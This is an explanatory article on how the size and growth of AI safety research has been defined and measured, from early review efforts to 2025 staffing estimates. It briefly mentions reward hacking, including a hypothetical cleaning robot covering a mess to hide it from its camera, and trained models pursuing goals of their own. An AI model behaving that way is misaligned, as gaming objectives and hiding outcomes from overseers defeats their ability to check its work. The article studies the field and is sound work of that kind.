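# The growth of AI safety research and the limits of keeping up with it

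## What counts as AI safety research and how its size is measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. It is done by AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies. The field grew from a few dozen people around 2015 to more than a thousand ten years later, and the number of papers grew faster than the number of people.

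"AI safety research" has a narrow and a broad sense, and much of the disagreement about the field's size comes from confusing them. In the narrow sense, it is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe unintended harm. This includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), and scalable oversight (supervising a system whose output people cannot easily check). The broad sense also includes work on the robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy and reliability of any AI system, even a program that sorts loan applications.

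*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, clearly counts as AI safety research in the narrow sense. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe it as an effort to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that AI researchers could work on. One problem it covers is reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way nobody wanted. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, counts only in the broad sense. They tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph and found that error rates depended on the combination of gender and skin colour.

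*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, is a borderline case of AI safety research. It studies inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. In an earlier paper by two of the three, changes too small to see made an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. Toner and Acharya count research on adversarial examples as safety research. Silva, working with Serena Oduro, counts it in *Whose Safety?* (2026) as safety research only when the target is a language model or an agent, and as reliability research when the target is a narrow vision model.

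Researchers disagree about which sense is right. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for the broad one. They say that defining the field by existential risk may shut out engineers who do safety work for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures. Silva criticizes the narrow sense for leaving out racial harm but still uses it for measurement, because AI developers' safety policies rest on it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe one side's complaint that talk of distant catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI harms now, and the other side's complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. A count in either sense is usable if the counter states which one it is. Problems arise when someone divides the number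 of papers counted in one sense by the number of people counted in the other.

### The definition behind ETO's Research Almanac

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that AI safety has no journal of its own and no category in the big repositories. This makes the research harder to count.

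AI researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, on a server called arXiv. Authors tag each paper with a subject, and the site's editors correct the tags. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained models on those tags to recognise papers on AI, computer vision, robotics and a few other subjects, according to the *Documentation* of its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles. There was no tag for safety, so ETO had to write a definition and get people to apply it.

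ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, counts a paper as AI safety research if it aims to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Safety has to be the paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated paper is not enough, and neither is a training method that makes models more accurate in general. Side effects have to follow directly from what a deployed system does, which excludes a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments. If a system's makers have not stated their intent, annotators assume that they meant nothing illegal or plainly objectionable.

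ETO includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring and even user training. It excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning, which makes its field a little smaller than the broad sense above. It also excludes theoretical ethics, studies of the field itself and research agendas. These rules can produce odd results, since a strict reading would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a research agenda but include *Gender Shades* as a study of unwanted bias.

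To test the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, which is not high for people using the same written definition. This disagreement also makes the labels less reliable for training a program to classify papers.

ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them keyword matches, applied them to a pool that also held 15,000 unread AI papers, and trained a classifier on the result. Tested against staff labels that had been held back, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% (the share of flagged papers that belong) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of true safety papers that it flags). These errors partly cancel in the total, so the count is only about 9% too high even though the list of papers is fairly inaccurate. For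 every 100 true safety papers, the classifier flags about 109 papers (79.8 / 0.731 ≈ 109), of which about 80 belong and 29 do not, and it misses about 20.

In practice the total may be further off. ETO drew its test papers partly from conferences and workshops that lean toward safety, but safety is rarer in AI research as a whole. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, puts it at about 2% between 2018 and 2023. When safety papers are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the papers counted as safety research. ETO asks users to treat its safety figures as estimates.

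### People, organisations, papers and shares

The most direct way to measure a field's size is to count the people working in it in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time researchers count as one. This measures the labour available, but it requires deciding who is in the field. A count based on a list of safety organisations misses university researchers who publish on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) but have never called themselves safety researchers.

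She is not a rare case. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, covers papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three big machine-learning conferences. It found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The post estimates that it missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which would still leave most of the papers without a known safety organisation or funder.

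Counting organisations is easier but less informative, because a two-person charity and Google DeepMind each count as one. An organisation's paper count also depends on how credit is assigned. In the LessWrong data, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had an author on 107.

Papers matter most for the question of keeping up because they are what researchers have to read, but a paper count misses a lot. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, even though they call these forums central platforms for some safety communities. Companies and militaries may never write up their research, and according to ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac, nobody can tell how much of this hidden work there is. The Almanac also covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Unpublished notes, such as a memo that circulates inside one laboratory or the record of a failed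 experiment, do not appear in any database.

Conference counts miss some areas of safety research more than others. The LessWrong survey found 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, but only nine were about AI control, the study of how to constrain a model that may be trying to do harm. The number is probably this low because control researchers mostly publish elsewhere. According to the survey, a large part of safety work comes out as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

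Including preprints fills part of this gap but risks counting papers twice, since the same paper often appears first on arXiv and later in conference proceedings. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly for this reason and partly because they haven't been peer reviewed. That is reasonable for studying who collaborates with whom, but it would be a poor choice for measuring how much research there is to keep up with, since safety research often appears first on arXiv. ETO includes preprints and merges duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts, references and other details, which works less well when a record has few of these details.

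The safety share is the fraction of all papers in a venue or database that are safety papers. Silva reports shares to separate the growth of safety research from the growth of the conferences. A share depends heavily on which papers are in the total. ETO's 2% is a share of all AI research, while the LessWrong survey's 8.3% is a share of ICLR and ICML papers in 2026, and is higher even though the survey uses a narrower definition of safety. A share also doesn't measure how much there is to read. If safety stays at 2% of the AI literature while that literature doubles, the number of safety papers doubles too.

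### Keywords, citation clusters and language models

Nobody can read all of the tens of thousands of candidate papers to decide which are safety papers, so studies need another way to select them. In a July 2023 report, Christian Schoeberl, Autumn Toney and James Dunham at CSET concluded that the method used to identify AI papers affects a study's findings.

The oldest way to measure the field is to search for keywords. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and added 117 more by following up citations from well-known ones. After reading the papers, they kept only 383, fewer than one in seven. Keyword searches return irrelevant papers partly because the words are ambiguous. As Silva notes, "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias"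 can be a statistical term.

Narrowing the list of words causes the opposite error, which is missing papers that are about safety. Toner and Acharya dropped "distributional shift", the standard name for a real safety problem, because researchers all over machine learning use it. Word lists also go out of date. Theirs, from 2022, includes "wireheading" and "corrigibility" but not red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. In Silva's later count, red-teaming is the second-largest topic in safety, with 19% of the papers.

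CSET groups papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other, on the assumption that papers on the same subject do so whatever words they use. Toner and Acharya started with the 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were AI papers and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then checked random samples of abstracts and removed any cluster with less than 40% relevant papers, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

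The method's weakness is that it includes or excludes whole clusters, even when only some of their papers are relevant. In the cluster on adversarial examples, an estimated 96% of papers were relevant. For one cluster on reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people), Toner and Acharya give 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, which suggests that such estimates are imprecise. Relevant papers also appear in clusters that were not selected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a mixed cluster with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was excluded because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The clusters also changed when CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, before the brief came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

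Since then researchers have turned to language models, which can take a word's context into account and cost little per paper. Silva used an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and everything else), based on their titles and abstracts and a written definition of each class. The model was instructed to keep a paper when in doubt, and it marked 3,172 as possible safety papers. A related model then scored how central safety was to each one, and removing those where it was a side note left 2,182.

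Nearly a third of the candidates thus fell at a single judgement, and it is the shakiest one in the study. When Silva ran a second model from another company on a sample of the safety and ethics candidates, the two agreed on 85% of these judgements, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies a pₑ of about 72%, which is high because most candidates pass, so two judges would often both say yes by chance. Kappa may therefore understate the method's reliability. A measure less affected by lopsided labels gives 0.79, and a human reviewer agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes. But the reviewer looked only at disputes, so the review could not catch mistakes that both models made.

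Language models also classify papers from their abstracts alone, so they exclude a paper that mentions its relevance to safety only in the last section and may include one whose abstract has a fashionable sentence about safety. Most importantly, the model applies whatever definition the researcher writes into the prompt. Silva's safety class was narrower than Roytburg and Miller's at overlapping conferences because theirs includes robustness and explainability. Roytburg and Miller also filtered papers by keyword first, so their language model never processed a paper that contained none of their 216 terms.

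### Doubling time

Growth figures come over different spans and in different units, and the doubling time puts them on one scale. It is the time a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at its current rate. A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction r each year reaches N₀(1 + r)ᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to 2N₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

For growth of 21% a year, r is 0.21, and the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.191, or about 3.6 years. Dividing 100 by 21 gives 4.8 years, which is too long because each year's growth builds on the last. The doubling time would be 4.4 years at 17% growth and 3.1 years at 25%.

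A database that includes half of all safety papers every year will show the same doubling time as one that includes them all, but a change in that share over time will distort the estimate. ETO warns that the latest two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete, so growth rates calculated up to the present will tend to be too low, and doubling times too long.

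## 2000 to 2021: when one reader could review a year's work

For its first fifteen years, AI safety research in the narrow sense was small enough that people could find its papers without a classifier. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the first organisation devoted to it in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. All of these except MIRI also studied other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, so the list makes the field look bigger than it was.

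Almost none of this work appeared at the big machine-learning conferences. Yudkowsky wrote long essays, which he posted mostly on LessWrong from 2009, and MIRI published technical reports on its own site. Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues wrote for philosophy journals such as *Minds and Machines*. A small conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person), which started in 2008, accepted some papers. Newcomers probably had more trouble finding the work than reading it, since they could read nearly all of it in a few free months.

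Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, counted fewer than 20 articles a year as late as 2017 on arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers. The figure gives a sense of the scale, but it is an undercount because the forum opened only in 2018 and the blogs where much of the early discussion happened are not included.

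A review of the responses that people had proposed to the risk from AGI also fitted into one journal article. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, was released by MIRI in 2013 and published in *Physica Scripta* at the end of 2014. It sorted the proposals into three groups: actions for society, such as regulating the research or giving it up; constraints around a system, such as running it in a sealed environment; and internal designs meant to make the system safe. Most of the material was argument, with very few experiments to report.

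### What widened the field, 2014 to 2016

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. It argued that people might be unable to correct a system far more capable than themselves once it was running, so they would have to work out how to control it beforehand. Much of this was already in papers and essays that few people had read. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk publicly recommended it that August.

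In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people who had been writing about the risks of AI. The conference produced an open letter and a list of research priorities, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Many of the recipients were university researchers outside the handful of specialist organisations, so anyone who followed the field through those organisations' websites would now miss part of it.

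*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016, from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A machine-learning researcher could work on any of its five problems without having a view on superintelligence. Most of the paper's examples involve a cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to cross the room faster (side effects) or cover a mess to hide it from its camera (reward hacking). It should not need a person to check every job (scalable oversight), try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or assume that what it learned in one building holds in another (distributional shift). Reward hacking and distributional shift, in particular, already occurred in ordinary systems, so researchers could run experiments on them straight away.

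### Larks's annual reviews

From 2016 to 2021 one person, writing as Larks, tried to review the field's output every year. He has a background in institutional investment and wanted to help donors decide which organisations to fund. He compared his job to a securities analyst's. He read what each organisation had produced, weighed it against the organisation's budget, and looked at how long its cash would last. He worked mainly from public documents and a few emailed questions.

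The series was narrow at first. One reader of the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* recommended it to "people who want an overview of MIRI and FHI research papers". By the 2021 edition, which covered December 2020 to November 2021, Larks was sending draft sections for comment to at least 22 organisations, including some funders. He told readers not to read it from start to finish, and gave each paper one of 21 tags so readers could search by topic.

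*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* credits Larks with evaluating "a large fraction" of that year's alignment research, and says that summarising a year's output would have been heroic even if he had drawn no judgements from it. He did this alongside a job. He opens his 2021 review by apologising for cutting corners, which he blames on work, a new child and computer games. He also admits that he generally had not checked the proofs in the papers.

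Reading across the whole field let Larks notice things that a database search would miss. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, deals with mesa-optimisers, the field's term for trained models that have come to pursue goals of their own. The accompanying forum post explains this clearly, but the term never appears in the paper, so a keyword search for "mesa" would not return it. Larks guessed that the omission was perhaps because of the paper's reviewers. He also looked up the publications of students who had won the Open Philanthropy foundation's AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019 and found that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety since 2019.

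He thought growth had brought in a lot of weak work, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics". Scientists usually ignore such papers, and he mostly did too, but he doubted that it was efficient for every reader to work out separately which papers were bad. Several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected had persuasive arguments that work he admired was poor.

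Larks's 2021 review was the last. It ends with an ad for a research assistant for the following year, so Larks evidently meant to continue. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey by a team, referred to "the late Larks reviews".

The volume of research may not explain why the series ended, although Larks did complain about it. He wrote that he had more ground to cover and less time to cover it in, and that he was spending more of that time collecting scattered information and less on analysis, problems that an assistant might have fixed.

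The same post describes other problems that look at least as serious. Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. The review was also becoming less useful to donors, its intended audience, because more of the best work was coming from companies they could not fund, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of the non-profits already had plenty of money. Larks did not give any of these problems as a reason for stopping, because he was not planning to stop when he wrote the post.

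### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah started the weekly Alignment Newsletter while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Someone at a CHAI seminar proposed that members take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah was already doing this for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. He tested the newsletter within CHAI for almost two months and sent the first public issue in April 2018.

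A year later it had 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that researchers in technical safety and AI strategy would account for only 100 to 200 of those, even if most of the researchers had signed up. He couldn't tell who many of the other subscribers were or why they were reading something so technical.

At first the summaries only helped researchers decide whether to read a paper, but later many were detailed enough to read instead of the paper. Shah also added his own opinions, because he thought people tend to overrate their own papers. He kept every entry in a public spreadsheet and described the newsletter as a changelog for it.

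An issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time, plus two to five hours from his co-writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. He estimated the total for the first year at 700 to 800 hours, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarising papers anyway. Deciding whether to include something took him around five minutes. He spent nearly all the time reading it closely and writing it up, so a better way of finding papers would have saved him little time.

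In April 2019 Shah wrote that the amount he wanted to cover had gone up a lot, especially since the Alignment Forum opened, and that he would not be able to keep up. A reader suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah replied that this would roughly double its length and that people wouldn't read most of it. He suspected they already weren't reading all of it. He also thought a full-time researcher did more good by doing research than by summarising everyone else's. So he planned to cover a smaller fraction of the work but still add links to the spreadsheet for papers he had not read.

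Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter slipped from weekly to fortnightly in the summer of 2019, and he advertised for contributors. By that September it had eight active summarisers, and everyone who worked on it could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Weekly issues resumed, but Shah reported in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) that more than half of the contributors had since stopped writing and he was again writing most of the content.

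By then the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, and each issue summarised fewer articles than two years before, although more alignment work was coming out. Shah said this was because his views had settled. In 2018 everything had seemed confusing and his opinions had changed every few months, but he now had a framework and chose articles partly by how well they fitted it. He warned readers that other researchers would choose quite different articles, and that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field. His summaries had also become longer, so he was not covering fewer articles for lack of room. Still, the growing literature probably made it easier for him to be selective, since a reader with strong views could now fill an issue with papers he found interesting.

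In 2022 the newsletter stopped for several months. Shah was working at DeepMind by then. In *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), released as a podcast on 5 July, he apologised and wrote that he had been very busy and was "also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to resume but did not promise a weekly schedule. The most recent audio edition in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is issue 173, from 21 July 2022.

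Shah attributed the long gap to a lack of time and motivation. He had foreseen three years earlier that there would be too much research to cover, and had dealt with it by covering less. Someone with the same 15 hours a week and more enthusiasm could have kept the newsletter going, but it would not have covered everything the field produced.

### Riedel and Deibel's database

Both of these projects depended on one person's memory and taste. In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue that anyone could search and extend. It covered research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

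Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without any worry about transformative AI, however useful it might be for safety. This rules out most work on adversarial examples, which ETO includes, as do Toner and Acharya. Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motives is subjective, but they did so because some safety researchers avoid mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances, and a stricter test would have penalised those researchers.

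The database was meant to include all formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a stated interest in safety, which came to about 360 items. It also held about 570 others, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, but this part was not meant to be complete. Trying to cover earlier years fully took too much work because organisations often had no full record of what they had published, so the years when one person could read everything are hard to reconstruct.

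The most surprising result was a fall in technical safety papers between 2019 and 2020, and the size of the fall depended on what went into the count:

| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers, 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers, all sources | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in technical papers. The pandemic was an obvious possible cause, but papers on governance, forecasting and strategy did not fall. New papers also take time to appear on an organisation's website or in someone else's bibliography, which would lower the count for the latest year, but this should have affected both kinds. Some research may have moved to blogs, but they had collected blog posts so haphazardly that the last row of the table is weak evidence. They told readers not to draw strong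 conclusions from any of the data.

Such a catalogue also could not cover research that was kept private. By 2020 MIRI kept its research private by default, and apart from some blog posts, its only entries for that year were papers it had first released as preprints several years earlier.

### Kirchner and colleagues' map of the literature

In June 2022, Kirchner and colleagues published a much larger collection. They complained that earlier catalogues left out relevant sources, had gone out of date and were hard for a program to read. They also thought that alignment researchers' preference for fast, informal communication had made the field hard for newcomers to navigate.

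They took 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, starting from Riedel and Deibel's list and adding to it by hand. They also included blogs, wikis, reports, books, 420 article summaries from Shah's newsletter and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and paid people to clean up some of the transcripts. With the general AI papers and LessWrong posts gathered for comparison, the dataset came to 53.6 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Much of it lies outside alignment research, but its size helps explain why they analysed it with software.

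The growth figures cover only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The number of articles per year rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 by 2022, which implies a doubling time of at most about 14 months. Part of this growth came from the forum being a new venue, where people published posts they would once have put on personal blogs, which the count did not include.

A few people wrote a large share of the research. Most researchers had published fewer than five articles, while six had published more than 60 each. This made the field easier to follow than one would expect from its totals, because reading a handful of prolific writers covered much of what was new.

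To find subfields, Kirchner and colleagues ran each article's title and abstract through a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract they used the opening paragraphs. A clustering algorithm then divided the articles into five groups, which they named after looking at who wrote most in each:

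| Subfield | What it studies | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 |
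| AI governance | Politics, economics, military affairs and ethics | 383 |

These figures add up to 3,201, about 350 more than the forum posts and arXiv papers together, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also chose the number of subfields, five, and acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. The broad pattern is still believable. Alignment foundations was the oldest subfield, and three writers (Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski) wrote or co-wrote up to a third of its articles. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work on language models and trained agents appeared mostly on arXiv, so a reader who followed only one would get a lopsided picture.

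Like Riedel and Deibel, they found a sharp drop in arXiv papers after 2019. This doesn't confirm the earlier result, because they had built on the same list. They suspected they were missing recent papers, so they trained a classifier to look for them.

Kirchner and colleagues trained the classifier to separate the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 papers on other topics that those papers had cited. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest, where it reached an AUC of 0.75. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher three times out of four, compared with two out of four by guessing. This is a fairly modest score, though Kirchner and colleagues call it good, and the task was hard because alignment papers tend to resemble the papers they cite. The classifier also rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which is a much easier test.

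They then applied it to every paper in arXiv's main AI category and kept the 4,621 that scored above 75%, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand. With these included, the drop after 2019 disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

Missing papers are a likely explanation for the drop, but the classifier's rising curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The AI category was growing quickly, so a classifier that wrongly flagged a constant fraction of the category's papers would also have produced a rising curve. And if most of the 4,621 were alignment papers, the hand-built bibliographies had been missing most of the field for years.

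### When full coverage by one reader ended

Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical papers for 2019, fewer than two a week, which one determined person could read. For 2020 they counted 161 items, including blog posts, or about three a week. Kirchner and colleagues counted 400 or more articles a year by 2022, or about eight a week. The three counts are based on different rules, and forum posts are usually shorter than papers, but a part-time reviewer could not have studied eight articles a week closely and also written them up.

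That puts the end of full coverage of narrowly technical work at about 2020. The two reviewers had struggled to keep up before then, partly because Larks also covered policy and strategy and Shah also summarised mainstream machine-learning papers. Both still had gaps in their coverage. Shah often skipped good work on the theoretical foundations of agents because he found it hard to understand, and his spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018. By 2021 CHAI was producing so many papers that Larks covered only those that interested him most. He also noted that much of the field's discussion had moved into private Google documents, most of which he could not see.

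## 2022 to 2026: how many people work in the field

The common estimate that about 1,100 people work on AI safety comes from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that the field had 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, mostly governance and policy. In September 2025, his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the two groups at about 600 and 500. On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold. The doubling is plausible, but much of the fivefold rise comes from a change in who was counted.

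Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400 FTEs, roughly three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This supports the 2022 count less than it appears to, because Hilton averaged three estimates, one of which was a slightly adjusted version of McAleese's. The most thorough attempt to include university researchers gave 580 technical FTEs, more than twice the 267 from McAleese's figures. Its interval ran from 125 to 1,848, so the number of academics to include was very uncertain.

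### How McAleese counted

McAleese first compiled a list of organisations, searching with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visiting their websites himself. For each one he noted the founding year and estimated the FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The technical list adds up to 629 FTEs, including 604 at organisations still active in 2025. The total in an earlier version was 620, partly because Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader spotted this, and the corrected list has one row with 30.

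Nobody had recorded totals for earlier years, so he estimated them by assuming that every organisation had had its present number of staff since its founding year. He then added up the active organisations for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year, doubling about every 3.2 years, and the number of FTEs grew by 21%, doubling about every 3.6 years.

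Under this assumption, all growth in the curve comes from new organisations, and hiring at existing ones is left out. Anthropic, for example, is counted as having 40 FTEs in both 2021, its first year, and 2025.

One reader thought the totals were levelling off in 2025, and McAleese replied that the year wasn't over yet. His list has five technical organisations from 2025 and 15 from 2024, so the missing months probably don't fully explain the apparent levelling off. Some of the newest organisations may also have been too obscure for him to find.

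### The dispute over 2015

McAleese's method gives about 50 technical FTEs for 2015. A reader who was around at the time remembered "at most 30 people" researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The method applies Google DeepMind's 2025 count of 30 safety FTEs to 2010, the year the company started.

He suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organisation at one FTE and let it grow in a straight line to its present size. He added that this would be wrong for organisations that grew quickly and then stopped. Applying both assumptions to his list of technical organisations gives very different histories:

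| Year | Present staff from the start | Steady growth from one FTE | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from one reader's memory |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | A few dozen, including non-technical staff, according to 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 300, from McAleese's count that year |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

The 2017 evidence comes from *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Steady growth fits the early years much better, but for 2022 it gives only about half the number McAleese counted at the time, so neither assumption works for the whole period.

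Between 2015 and 2025, the estimated technical total grows by 27% a year if each organization's staff numbers stay constant, and by 37% a year if they grow steadily. McAleese's 21% is probably too low as a long-run average because his method puts too many people in the early years.

His 2022 model assumed steady growth and estimated it at 28% a year. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. In a 2024 answer to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, he applied the same 28% to his total of 400, which gives about 580 people after a year and a half. He suspected the true number could be much higher, because academic work on AI safety had probably grown faster than the new non-profits.

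### Who is missing from the technical count

Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years were all upward. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that estimate to over 100. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people he had missed, the true current number was probably also higher than his latest count, by 50 to 100%. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600.

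McAleese said he made the revisions because he had added organisations and stopped assuming steady growth. Dropping that assumption seems to explain the whole change for 2016. If the organisations on his new, longer list had grown steadily from one FTE, they would have had only about 34 FTEs that year, which is still under 50. So the revisions are poor evidence of an undercount.

In 2022 McAleese listed 20 technical organisations, but 39 of those on his 2025 list already existed in 2022, so he had missed about half of the ones he now knows of. Some staff of the missed organisations were probably included in his 2022 count anyway, in a separate group of about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations. The 2025 count has no such group, so it leaves out anyone working alone, except for two people who have their own rows.

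The company figures also look low. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 make up 15% of the technical total. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

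University researchers are probably the largest group missing from the count, as the affiliations on conference papers suggested. A reader who works on technical safety in academia raised this objection and suggested checking Chinese research institutes, since the technical list has only one Chinese group, at Peking University. McAleese agreed that he had left out researchers who split their time between safety and other work on language models. An FTE count should include part of their time, but nobody has measured how much.

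The training programmes' own figures also suggest that 1,100 is too low. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. That is about nine tenths of McAleese's total. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, trained 446 fellows in its first four years, and it says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security. That makes roughly 330 people, some of whom are presumably former BlueDot students too. McAleese probably missed many people, and the programmes probably also use a looser definition of an AI safety job.

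### The non-technical count

McAleese's non-technical figures are harder to use. He writes that a straight line fits them well and that it describes growth of about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises. A line fitted to the totals from his table adds about 33 FTEs a year, which is 33% growth from a total of 100 and less than 7% from a total of 500.

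The 30% probably comes from comparing the first year with the last. His table has one non-technical organisation in 2010 (DeepMind, with 10 FTEs) and 45 in 2025 (with 489 FTEs). That is compound growth of 29% a year for organisations and 30% for FTEs. But the 2010 figure is based on DeepMind's current governance staff, not the number it had that year. If it had one governance employee then, the same calculation would give FTE growth of 51% a year.

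The fivefold rise since 2022 is not reliable either. The earlier count covered researchers, mainly in governance and policy, while the later one includes campaigners, among them 20 FTEs at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI. Only about a third of the 489 FTEs are at organisations that McAleese labels as research, although some he labels as governance also publish a lot.

McAleese also counted some of the same places more generously. His figure for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from about 4 people in 2022 to 25 in 2025. A member of the centre told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and he accepted that 25 might be too high.

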